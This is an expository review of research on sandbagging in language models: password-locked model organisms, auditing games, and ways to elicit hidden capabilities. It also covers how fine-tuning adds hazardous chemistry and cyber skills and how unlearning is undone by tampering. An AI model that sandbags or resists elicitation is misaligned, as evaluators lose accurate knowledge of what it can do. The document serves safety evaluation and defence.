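In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues made models' hidden skills harder to recover. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), they compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it runs. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions and coding tasks. Some models had only a password lock, while others also had circuit breaking, which is training that diverts the model's activations so that it can't produce the hidden answers. Prompting and fine-tuning could both recover hidden skills, but steering failed, and on code only fine-tuning worked. Hofstätter and colleagues therefore recommended fine-tuning.

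Le and colleagues dispute part of that verdict. They found that the locked and unlocked states of a model have different values along one direction in its activations. In a small Qwen model, the locked state was at −28 and the unlocked state at +68. As they raised the value, accuracy stayed low and then rose sharply at roughly +31, about 61% of the way across. Cruder steering that sets the value to zero fails because it stops short of this threshold. In the Qwen model, it recovered only 26% of the difference between locked and unlocked scores, while setting the value to +68 unlocked the model.

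They tried this on eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, and it recovered 94–101% of the difference on multiple-choice questions, as much as fine-tuning did. On the models that Hofstätter and colleagues released, it recovered 99% and 94% for two versions of Mistral-7B but only 44% for Gemma-2-9B. It also worked on three models specialised in code, but it was less reliable on a general model and did not work on models with circuit breaking.

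However, steering requires knowing where the unlocked state is. In the password-lock experiments, Le and colleagues found it by running the model with the password. A few examples of the model performing honestly could replace the password, but an evaluator who doesn't know whether a model is hiding anything can't easily identify them. Fine-tuning only requires correct answers to the problems, which anyone with the relevant expertise can write. Steering could still be a useful second check for an evaluator who has the weights.

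Fine-tuning results are more complicated for a newer and larger model. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) password-locked Qwen-3.6-35B-A3B so that, when asked to find the security flaw in a short piece of code, it withheld the harder flaws unless it was given the password. They then applied the same treatments to the locked and original models and counted how many of the harder flaws each reported.

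| Treatment | Locked model | Original model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.7% | 71.2% |
| Request with one solved example | 13.7% | 81.0% |
| Ten rounds of questioning by a weaker model | 39.2% | 76.5% |
| Brief training on unrelated conversations | 31.4% | 32.0% |
| Two training steps on a weaker model's answers to similar problems | 61.4% | 23.5% |

After training on unrelated conversations, the locked model found 31.4% of the flaws, less than half of what the original found with a plain request. The same training cut the original model's score to 32.0%, so it had almost certainly removed the lock and damaged the underlying skill. A real evaluation has no unlocked original to compare with, so a tester could easily mistake this damage for a lack of ability.

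In the last row, two training steps on a weaker model's answers raised the share of these flaws that the locked model found from 0.7% to 61.4%. The weaker model finds only 7.8% of them itself, so the locked model can't have learned the skill from it. Because the same two steps sharply reduced the original model's score, the exact figures depend heavily on the model's state when training begins. The test set was also small, with 51 harder flaws and three attempts at each for most treatments.

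### The auditing games

Researchers also use password-locked models as stand-ins for models that sandbag, meaning that they strategically underperform and so can look safer than they are. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) trace sandbagging to two sources. Sometimes a developer trains or instructs the model to underperform. In other cases the behaviour emerges from what the model has learned, though researchers have so far seen this mainly in controlled settings.

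In all the studies above, the researchers knew which models had hidden abilities. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic instead split into two teams. The red team prepared five models, and the blue team had to work out which were underperforming and on which tasks.

Two of the five models, Cedar and Oak, were sandbagging. Both started as Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and had learned to imitate the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct unless a trigger was present. Cedar did this on many kinds of task, while Oak did it only in hacking exercises that required tools. The other three models did not sandbag and were included to cause false alarms. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages in the middle of its reasoning. Yew was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with extra layers that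 did nothing, so that it looked larger than it was.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations, but could not train the models. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and concluded that only Cedar was fit to deploy. Prompting was especially misleading, because many prompts, including some unrelated to the task, raised the honest models' scores as much as Cedar's.

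In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune. It mostly trained each model on a single correct demonstration of the task. Cedar's scores rose sharply across tasks, which raised the team's confidence that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. The team also became less suspicious of Maple. But it ran out of time to train on tasks that used tools, and it lowered its estimate for Oak, which it had correctly identified as sandbagging in the first phase. In the end, it classified two of the five models correctly.

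Analysis after the game showed that training on one demonstration would have exposed Oak too, raising its score on the hacking exercises by 35 percentage points. On every task where a model was sandbagging, training on one correct demonstration of that task fully restored the hidden performance. This agrees with Greenblatt and colleagues' results, though the game used models ten times larger and had people trying to defeat the test. However, the two sandbagging models came from the same base model, and Taylor and colleagues warn that a password lock may be easier to remove than sandbagging that arises from a model's own reasoning.

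Two other kinds of training did much less. Training Oak on a general reasoning task raised its score on that task by 7 points but didn't improve its score on the hacking exercises, so evaluators can miss a model that holds back selectively if they train it on the wrong task. Training the models to stop refusing didn't raise the scores of either sandbagging model, and it lowered performance on most tasks. Some earlier studies had found that this training works, often with examples closer to the tasks being tested. A helpful-only model may therefore still hide abilities that a test needs to find. Taylor and colleagues suggest that training that targets only open refusals could accidentally teach a model to underperform quietly.

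The game also showed that removing sandbagging is easier than detecting it. Training on one demonstration raised Baobab's score on a hard science test by 10 points, and the blue team wrongly took this as a sign of sandbagging. Baobab was not sandbagging. The team also kept the training checkpoint that scored highest on the evaluation itself, which would tend to exaggerate gains in models that aren't sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on the task under evaluation whether or not they suspect sandbagging, because this corrects both deliberate and accidental underperformance.

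### Telling revealed abilities from taught ones

That recommendation does not cover how to interpret a gain from training. In a locked model, the evaluator can compare the gain with the improvement from the password alone. Oak gained 35 points from one demonstration of a hacking exercise but only 13 from the password, so at most 13 of the 35 points can be the skill that the lock had hidden. The rest came from something else that the demonstration changed, such as how the model used its tools. An ordinary model has no password, so the evaluator has to rely on indirect evidence.

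The amount of training needed is one clue to whether fine-tuning brought out an existing skill or taught a new one. Donoway and colleagues explain that a single example can have a large effect on a model that already has the skill. The question "What is 2 + 2?" could call for the answer "4", or for a description such as "a simple addition problem". A model that can give both may need only one example to show which is wanted. A new skill with many parts takes more examples to learn. Suppose a task has 20 separate rules, and each example illustrates one of them at random. No single example could teach the whole task, and it takes about 72 examples on average for every rule to appear at least once. In Donoway and colleagues' toy model of this case, the gain from each new example grows as the examples come close to covering all the parts, and then falls.

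A fast gain can also come from learning the answer format. If the test accepts only "The answer is X" and the model has been writing just "X", one example will fix many wrong scores without making the model more skilled. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend measuring only the part of the output that contains the answer, or first converting all answers to the same form.

The content of the training examples is better evidence. If a model trained on poor answers becomes much better than the source of those answers, as Finke and colleagues' locked model did, it must have had the skill already. Greenblatt and colleagues saw a weaker form of this effect when they trained locked models on answers from the model that the lock imitated. Those answers were no better than what the locked model was already producing, yet its score rose slightly on two of the four tasks.

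It also helps to test the model on tasks unlike the training examples. When the blue team trained Cedar on one science question, its score on the hacking exercises rose by 17 points, and a science question can't have taught it to hack. By contrast, one demonstration of tic-tac-toe brought most models close to a perfect score because the computer opponent always responded the same way, so a model could win every time by repeating the moves it had seen. It might have lost to a different opponent. Improvement on unrelated tasks suggests that training revealed an existing ability, but it doesn't show that the model had been sandbagging. Even the honest 8-billion-weight Llama gained 10 points on a reasoning test after training on a single coding example.

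### Where fine-tuning falls short

Almost all of this success depends on having correct answers to train on. Open-ended work such as research may have no reference answer. Even where good answers exist, Taylor and colleagues point out that training a reasoning model to copy another model's demonstrations can disrupt its distinctive way of working through problems. Good demonstrations also become harder to get as models improve, because nobody can write a demonstration of a skill beyond that of the best human experts. As a result, the most important tests for a frontier model may have the weakest demonstrations.

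Weak supervision may sometimes be enough to bring out hidden abilities. In *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training With Weak Supervision* (2026), Finke and colleagues report recovering almost all the hidden performance of password-locked models and of models instructed to underperform. They first trained these models on a weaker model's worked answers, then used RL with the weaker model as the judge. If this holds for abilities that nobody planted, evaluators would not need a teacher as good as the model they are testing. They would still need a judge that can recognise a better answer than it could write, which is plausible when the answer is a computer program that either runs or crashes, but much less so when it is a research plan.

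RL also needs the model to succeed occasionally. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

In 1,000 attempts, a model that succeeds once in 100 tries will almost certainly produce a success for RL to reinforce. For a model that succeeds once in 100,000 tries, the chance is about 1%. Such a model could have the full skill and still produce no successes to reinforce, as largely happened with the locked mathematics models. Greenblatt and colleagues' locked models had also learned to make at least a poor attempt, so RL could work less well when an ability is hidden without deliberate locking. Researchers are also studying whether models could resist elicitation, for example by doing well only during training or by failing so consistently that there are no successes to reward.

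If evaluators can neither demonstrate a task nor judge the results, they can only train the model on other tasks and hope that the improvement carries over. It carried over for Cedar but not for Oak. Evaluators could not have told from a low score after such training whether the model lacked the skill or was hiding it.

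## Adding domain skills from specialised data

Training can also give a model skills it does not already have. Someone who wants a model to work in law or engineering may train it on a specialised corpus of text or tasks from that field. An adversary could do the same in a hazardous field, so evaluators need to know how much such training adds. In published experiments, the effect ranges from slightly lowering a model's score to more than tripling it.

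### Four routes

| Route | What the model trains on | What it can change | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pre-training | Articles, textbooks and other texts from the field | Familiarity with the field's facts and vocabulary | The texts rarely show the tasks that users will set |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Answers from experts or a stronger model | How the model applies its knowledge, such as the order of steps and the level of detail | The model may copy the weaknesses of those answers |
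| RL on tasks with checkable results | Its own attempts and a program's scores for them | How reliably it finds a solution, including solutions nobody has written down | The model must sometimes succeed before training can help |
| Training to use tools | Examples or scored attempts that involve a search engine, calculator or code interpreter | What the model can look up or compute instead of recalling | The gain depends on having the tools |

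A result is checkable if a program can check whether it is correct. For example, in *Minerva* (2026), which trains models for defensive security analysis, a program extracts the final answer from the model's response, compares it with the correct label, and awards a score from 0 to 1, with partial credit for some near misses. Developers often combine these routes, as OpenAI did when it trained gpt-oss in biology and cybersecurity for its worst-case test.

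### Field texts and new facts

The most careful tests of continued pre-training come from medicine. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) compared ten medical language models with the general models they were built from. The models in each pair differed only in medical training. The researchers chose the best prompt for each model separately and counted only statistically significant differences.

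On questions about clinical notes, with three solved examples in the prompt, the medical model did better in 26.7% of comparisons, tied in 16.7% and did worse in 56.7%. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), a shorter version of the study, covers seven of these models on exam-style questions, where the medical models did better in 12.1% of comparisons, tied in 49.8% and did worse in 38.2%.

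Jeong and colleagues also fine-tuned both models in each pair on practice questions for each test. The medical models then had a small but statistically significant lead of 1.6 percentage points on exam-style questions, and no such lead on clinical notes.

Developers had claimed much more, partly because of how they made their comparisons. Some compared a medical model with unrelated models of a different size. Many used one fixed prompt for every model, although a prompt that suits one model can make another perform worse. Few checked whether the difference could be due to chance. The general models may also have been pre-trained on much of the same medical literature, in which case the extra training would mostly have repeated it.

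The finding is firm for public medical texts and for models of that generation, which had 7 to 70 billion parameters. It is much weaker evidence about a corpus missing from pre-training, such as a company's private records. All the questions had fixed answers, so the study can't rule out gains in open-ended work.

Fine-tuning can teach a model new facts, but slowly. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* by fine-tuning Google's PaLM 2-S on different mixtures of known and unknown facts. Before fine-tuning, they asked the model each question with ten different sets of solved examples and sampled many answers. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the answers was correct.

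The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. When its accuracy on separate questions peaked, it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes through the data, it had learned them all, but it had also become worse at recalling facts it knew before. A simple equation described the pattern well:

accuracy in % ≈ 36.9 + 7.3*k* − 8.3*u*.

Here *k* is the fraction of the whole training set made up of known examples that the model has learned, and *u* is the same fraction for unknown examples. Suppose half the training set is known and half unknown. If the model has learned only the known half, the predicted accuracy is about 40.6%. Once it has learned the unknown half too, the prediction falls to about 36.4%.

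*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports a similar drawback. Fine-tuning on new individuals quickly damaged a model's knowledge of the old ones, while the new facts took longer to learn, and mixing old data back in helped only partly. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that newly learned answers also become more probable in contexts where they don't belong. Several groups have found that training a model on new facts leads to new errors, so this claim is fairly firm, although most of the evidence comes from short factual questions. An adversary might not care if a model forgets unrelated facts, but invented details in a technical answer could make the answer useless.

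### Learning from a stronger model's answers

Supervised fine-tuning can add skills in a domain even when the training answers come from a neighbouring field. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open-weight models on a closed model's answers to harmless questions in a field close to a hazardous one, then tested them on eight hazardous chemistry tasks. The open-weight models were versions that no longer refused, so the training could not have helped just by making them more willing to answer.

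To express the gain, they used the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (tuned − weak) / (strong − weak).

"Weak" is the open-weight model's score before this training, "tuned" is its score afterwards, and "strong" is the score of a more capable model. Suppose the weak model scores 30 on a test of contract translation, the strong model 80 and the tuned model 50. The tuned model has recovered 20 of the 50 points between the weak and strong models, or 40%.

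Llama 3.3 70B closed 38.8% of the gap between its score and that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the researchers tested with its safeguards bypassed. In two control experiments, they trained Llama on similar amounts of data, using its own answers in one and ordinary textbooks in the other. These had little effect or lowered its score. The textbook result agrees with the medical studies, and together the controls suggest that the stronger model's answers supplied something Llama couldn't get from its own answers or from textbooks.

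The gain grew with the ability of the model that wrote the answers. With answers from Claude 4 Opus, the same Llama model recovered 71.1% of the original gap to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For both Anthropic and OpenAI models, each newer release tested gave a larger gain than the one before. An open-weight model can therefore become more dangerous after its release, even if training methods don't improve, because there are better models to learn from. More data also helped. Performance on some tasks was still rising at the largest amount tested, but on others it had levelled off at a twentieth of that amount.

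The subject of the answers also mattered. Harmless data from the closest field recovered 33.7% of the gap, compared with 16.9% for biology and 7.4–11.2% for more distant parts of chemistry. The answers in all these sets were similar in length and format, so most of the gain can't have come from copying the stronger model's style. Directly harmful data recovered 50.9%, after the researchers had removed anything that mentioned the substances in the test. Safeguards that forced an adversary to use harmless data would have cut the gain by about a third.

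Kaunismaa and colleagues call the process elicitation. But performance on some tasks was still improving after thousands of examples, far more than the password-locked models usually needed, so the model may also have learned something new. Whether it did makes little difference when judging how dangerous the tuned model is.

Recovery measures how much of the gap between the weak and strong models' scores was closed. A recovery of 39% therefore does not mean that the model succeeds at 39% of the tasks or would be 39% as useful to an attacker. The measure also becomes unstable when the two models score almost the same. A gain of 5 points counts as 100% if they score 70 and 75, but as 10% if they score 30 and 80. On one task, Llama recovered about 180% because it scored well above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If that result belongs to the run that averaged 71.1% across eight tasks, the other seven averaged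 about 56%.

### How grading changes the result

The same training looked much more effective under a keyword rubric, which put Llama's recovery at 61.5% instead of 38.8%. To build such a rubric, researchers collect several good answers from a strong model and list the technical terms that recur in them. They then grade an answer by counting how many of those terms it contains.

Kaunismaa and colleagues developed a different scoring method because an answer can score well on a rubric and still fail in practice. They divided each task into three or four subgoals and had a judge model compare the tested answer with several reference answers on each subgoal. The score runs from 0 to 8, and 4 means the answer is as good as the references. The references need not be correct, because they only provide a consistent standard for comparison.

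| Check on the grading method | Comparison with reference answers | Keyword rubric | Preferring the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with experts about which of two answers was better | 88% | 75% | 72% |
| Planted mistakes that lowered the score | 50.9% | 10.5% | Not tested |

The experts judged 120 pairs of answers from four of the eight tasks. With so few pairs, each percentage has a margin of error of roughly 6 to 8 points, so the rubric may be no better than choosing the longer answer. A model can easily learn to write longer answers from a wordier model, so the researchers controlled answer length in nearly all their experiments.

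Another check used published, expert-verified procedures for harmless work. The comparison method gave these an average score of 4.6, compared with 2.6 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers and 0.8 for Llama's. About 40% of the rubric's keywords appeared in the verified procedures and in Llama's answers, but 82% appeared in Claude's. The rubric was evidently measuring how much an answer resembled Claude's. This is a serious flaw when the model under test has just trained on Claude's answers, and it probably explains much of the difference between 61.5% and 38.8%.

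A single error can make a whole technical procedure fail. If an answer has ten independent steps and each has a 90% chance of being right, all ten will be right only 35% of the time. A rubric that gives a point for each correct step would still award about 90% on average. The comparison method can penalise a critical error more heavily, but it missed about half of the planted mistakes. In addition, no one carried out any of the procedures.

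There is therefore good evidence that the training improved the written answers, and that closer data and stronger teachers improved them more. The 39% figure is less certain because it depends on one grading method and eight tasks. The experiment did not test whether the tuned model would help someone do real harm.

### Training on security exercises

Grading is simpler in capture-the-flag exercises, which developers use both to train models in cybersecurity and to test them. The model has to find a hidden string of text, the flag, in a practice system built with deliberate weaknesses, and a computer can instantly check whether the flag is correct.

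In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned open-weight models on 9,464 records of a model working through cybersecurity exercises in a simulated environment. They then tested the models on 323 other exercises at three levels of difficulty. Qwen3-32B's overall score rose from 22.0% to 33.4%, and Qwen3-8B's from 13.3% to 23.2%.

| Level | Exercises | Before training | After training |
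|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 91 | 65.9% | 82.4% |
| University | 192 | 4.7% | 13.5% |
| Professional | 40 | 5.0% | 17.5% |

The number of exercises the model solved rose from about 71 to 108. Its score on the professional exercises more than tripled, but that was a gain of only five exercises. It still failed most of the university and professional exercises.

The same group then built real practice systems and kept only the solutions that had found the flag. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), training on 486 of these solutions raised Qwen3-32B's score from 22.0% to 31.9%, nearly as much as the 9,464 simulated records had. The score rose almost linearly with more data. Checking the solutions probably made each example more valuable, although the two datasets also differed in other ways.

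RL can train a model on such exercises without worked solutions. Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025), in *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on codebreaking exercises and let it run short programs. They report that the share of new exercises it solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 35% to 88%. The paper gives a lower starting score elsewhere, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The trained model also improved on two outside tests, one of which included exercises unrelated to codebreaking.

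At first the model often wrote a suitable program but made up the output instead of running it. During training, the share of its programs that ran without errors rose from 39% to 56%, mostly within the first 30 steps. The share of answers in the required format rose from 40% to nearly 80% within the first 50 steps. The share of correct solutions rose more gradually, from 10% to 30% over the whole run. Much of the early progress therefore came from using tools and formatting answers more reliably, which would help with almost any exercise that needs tools. Muzsai and colleagues likewise credit the gains to tool use and more methodical reasoning.

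A correct flag does not always prove skill, however. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined the full records of 1,435 attempts by six newer models. Depending on the set of exercises, only 62–87% of the flags found came with evidence that the model had broken into the system. In other cases, a model had come across an exposed flag or remembered a published solution. Counting only verified break-ins lowered every model's score by 17.4–22.6% and changed the models' ranking. Some of the unverified solutions were still legitimate. Human reviewers examined 127 flags that first appeared in a model's reasoning and concluded that the model had worked out 115 of them.

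The same problem affects training, because a method that keeps every solution with a correct flag also keeps the shortcuts. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) adds that training and test exercises may come from overlapping sets of competitions, and calls for standard ways to keep them apart. Zhuo and colleagues removed material that overlapped with their tests, but a base model's pre-training data may already have included published solutions. That would raise its score both before and after fine-tuning, and might also inflate the measured gain if fine-tuning taught the model to use solutions it had memorised. The direction of these results is well established, since all three model families and both training sets showed improvement, but it is unknown how much of that improvement would carry over to unfamiliar real systems.

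### How much RL adds

RL often adds only a little to good supervised fine-tuning. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026), supervised fine-tuning raised a model's score on an international contest's problems from 21.7% to 46.7%, and RL then raised it to 48.5%. Without the supervised stage, 30 steps of RL raised the score to only 24.9%.

Part of the reason is that the model learned by comparing several of its own attempts at a problem. If they all succeed or all fail, there is nothing to compare. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that a group of *n* independent attempts contains both successes and failures is

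1 − *p*^*n* − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With eight attempts, the chance of at least one success and one failure is 99% when the model succeeds half the time, but only about 8% when it succeeds 1% or 99% of the time. RL is therefore most effective on problems of medium difficulty, and a set of tasks can be too easy as well as too hard. Muzsai and colleagues had to train on easy exercises because the model rarely solved the hard ones and earned points for correct formatting instead.

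Even a large gain from RL may not mean that the model has learned a new skill. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) describes a base model that solved 41.7% of a set of maths problems and an RL-trained version that solved 75.1%. When the base model continued from the opening words of the RL-trained model's answers, it solved 77.7%. When the RL-trained model continued from the base model's openings, it solved only 43.7%. RL seems to have mostly taught this model to begin its answers in a way that led to careful reasoning, and a prompt could have done the same. This is strong evidence about one model with 7 billion weights, but other models may well learn more from RL.

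A test's scoring rule can also hide progress. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) reports that training on tool use raised a model's score on 500 tool-use tasks from about 48 to 56. Further RL helped the model complete more parts of the tasks but did not raise the official score, which counts a task only if the model passes a threshold. An evaluator who looked only at that score would have concluded that the further RL did nothing.

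### Gains expressed as training compute

A gain of 10 points on a security test is hard to compare with one of 10 points in chemistry. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit. They asked how much more computing power developers would have had to spend on pre-training to get the same improvement. If *C* is the computing power used to train the original model, and *C*′ is what a model of the same kind would need to match the improved version without the improvement, then

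compute-equivalent gain = *C*′ / *C*.

For example, suppose a model took 10 units of computing power to train, and fine-tuning raises its score from 40 to 55. If a model without the fine-tuning would need 50 units to reach 55, the compute-equivalent gain is 5.

Davidson and colleagues estimated this from other researchers' published results. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-weight model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing power to train, so the gain was equivalent to multiplying training computing power by more than 20. Teaching the model to use tools cost about 0.1% as much as its original training. Fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's detailed explanations gave a gain of about 10 times, for about 2.5% of the original training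 cost. Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific data gave about 5 times on science tests and more than 67 times on mathematics, for about 10%. Most of the fine-tuning they reviewed cost less than 1%.

The researchers did not have much confidence in any single estimate, and a very large one can mislead. Training a model to follow instructions had a gain of more than 3,900 on tests of that skill. More pre-training does little to make a model follow instructions, so almost any direct training looks enormous by comparison, but the model did not become thousands of times more capable. The gains are also often limited to one field, whereas more pre-training tends to help in every field.

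Newer results show the same pattern. After security training, Qwen3-8B scored slightly higher than the untrained Qwen3-32B, a model four times its size. *Acquire, Repair, Preserve* (2026) reports that training a 2-billion-weight model to play dialogue games raised its score from 10.67 to 38.92, compared with 31.91 for an untrained 9-billion-weight model. Cheap training can therefore make up for a large difference in size on a narrow task. Davidson and colleagues suggested that developers allow for this with a safety buffer, introducing protections before a model reaches the capability level they consider dangerous.

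### What predicts a large gain

The best-supported predictor of improvement is how close the training data is to the task. In the chemistry experiments, the gain shrank quickly as the data's subject moved further from the tasks. The dialogue-game model also improved much less on games outside its training domain, where its score rose from 3.72 to 7.88. Variants of a single word game accounted for 82.5% of the improvements there, and the model completed fewer games than before. Medical texts cover the right subject, but reading articles is a different task from interpreting a doctor's notes. An evaluator who wants to know what an adversary could achieve should therefore train the model on examples of the task itself.

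A stronger base model reliably reaches a higher final score, but the evidence that it gains more from training is mixed. With the 486 checked solutions, Qwen3 gained 5.6 points at both 8 and 14 billion weights and 9.9 points at 32 billion. With the simulated records, the older Qwen2.5 gained 6.0 points at 7 billion weights, 10.8 at 14 billion and only 4.6 at 32 billion. In chemistry, the 70-billion-weight Llama recovered 38.8% of its gap and the 8-billion-weight one 24.7%, but the smaller model probably had a wider gap, so it could have gained just as many points.

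Checkable rewards help most when a model can already solve some of the tasks and fails at others through poor habits, as Muzsai and colleagues' model did. After thorough supervised fine-tuning, these rewards may add only a point or two. It is well established that they make training possible without expert answers, but nobody can yet predict the size of the gain from the reward alone. They are also much easier to build for software than for laboratory work, where a program can't check from the text whether a procedure would succeed.

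## Restoring knowledge that was filtered out or unlearned

Because fine-tuning easily removes refusals, some developers try to keep hazardous knowledge out of the model. They can use unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose its knowledge of a topic, or pre-training filtering, which removes texts about the topic from the pre-training data so that the model never learns it.

In principle, filtering should be harder to undo than unlearning. Many unlearning methods interfere with how a model processes a topic. RMU, a common one, pushes the activations that hazardous text produces towards a random pattern and tries to leave all other activations alone. The knowledge may still be in the weights, in which case fine-tuning only has to undo the interference. If filtering has worked, the model never learned the topic, so an adversary must teach it, which takes a suitable corpus and more training.

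### Eight unlearning methods under attack

Che and colleagues tested how durable unlearning is. They used eight methods to remove dual-use biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and for each method they saved eight versions of the model at different stages of unlearning. They also included one model published by another group, for a total of 65. They measured the targeted knowledge with WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the WMDP question set.

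Each model then underwent eleven attacks. Five used the prompt, and the other six tampered with the model itself: two disturbed its activations, one deleted some of its weights, one fine-tuned it on harmless text, and two fine-tuned it on biology papers.

A model that has forgotten everything has also forgotten biology, so the researchers subtracted any loss of general ability from the knowledge removed:

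unlearning score = [(*W* − *W*′) − (*U* − *U*′)] / (*W* − chance).

*W* and *W*′ are the WMDP-Bio scores before and after unlearning, and random guessing scores 0.25. *U* and *U*′ are general ability before and after unlearning, weighted half on MT-Bench and a quarter each on the multiple-choice tests MMLU and AGIEval. MT-Bench uses long written answers, so it can detect a loss of fluency. The original model scores 0 by definition, and a model that guesses on WMDP-Bio but has lost no general ability scores 1.

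The table shows the version of each method with the highest unlearning score.

| Method | WMDP-Bio | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | MT-Bench | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
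| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

Representation rerouting, the technique behind circuit breaking, did best. It cut the model's WMDP-Bio score by 0.44 and its general ability by only 0.01, for an unlearning score of 0.43 / 0.45, or 0.96. Prompt attacks then raised the WMDP-Bio score by only 0.02, but tampering raised it to 0.66, close to the original model's score.

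Only TAR resisted tampering. Just one of nine fine-tuning runs raised its score by more than 10 percentage points. But the TAR model could barely write fluently, and its general ability fell by 0.38, nearly as much as the 0.42 drop in its WMDP-Bio score.

The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, yet they raised the score by more than 30 percentage points for every unlearning method that had preserved general ability. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by over 25 points. Such fast gains suggest that most of the knowledge was still in the model.

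However, some of the recovery could be test-taking skill. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. A model could learn a shortcut like this without recovering any biology, but that shortcut alone would not raise its score to 66%.

### Predicting unseen prompt attacks

Tampering may be relevant even to a closed model whose users can only send prompts. Tests with prompts give only a lower bound on how well prompt attacks can work, so Che and colleagues asked whether tampering could help predict the success of prompt attacks that nobody has tried yet. They used their five prompt attacks, which had played no part in the unlearning, as stand-ins for untried ones.

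The study found that the success of fine-tuning attacks correlates with that of unseen prompt attacks and usually exceeds it. The correlation was clearest for milder kinds of tampering: fine-tuning on harmless text, deleting weights and disturbing activations. Fine-tuning on biology papers was more useful as a cautious estimate of the worst case. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of the two biology runs recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of the five prompt attacks.

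The UK AI Security Institute also supplied its own prompt attack, which it kept secret from the researchers outside the institute. The correlations were weaker for this attack, but fine-tuning still did at least as well as it did on 60 of the 65 models. In a separate test, the researchers predicted each model's worst result under prompt attacks from its results under four other attacks. The correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 when all four were prompt attacks and 0.83 when the four could include tampering.

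A developer could therefore fine-tune its own closed model to get a cautious estimate of what prompting might draw out, but the estimate can be far too high. For representation rerouting, fine-tuning recovered about 40 points, while the best prompt attack recovered 2. The 65 models are also less varied than 65 separately developed models would be, since all of them come from one 8-billion-weight model and most are successive versions from the same few training runs. Fine-tuning also tended to beat prompting on nine refusal-trained models, all built on the same Llama model, but nine were too few to establish a correlation.

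### Leaving a topic out of pre-training

To test filtering, O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one model on all the data, and for others they first removed documents related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed any document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pre-training documents. For the last stage of training, a looser version used a small classifier to keep some of the harmless documents that the list had caught. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

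The researchers also made WMDP-Bio harder to game. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer without showing it the other options. On the second version, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing. Their general ability was no lower than the unfiltered model's.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on text about the missing topic for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues say the filtered models resisted this training up to that point, more than ten times as long as the best safeguards added after pre-training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes the same figures as the amount of training needed to recover the lost performance.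 On either reading, filtering delayed recovery but did not rule it out.

In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats. Circuit breaking rapidly stopped working, so the unfiltered model beneath it must have kept the knowledge. The filtered models' scores did not change. This is the best evidence that filtering and unlearning leave a model in different states.

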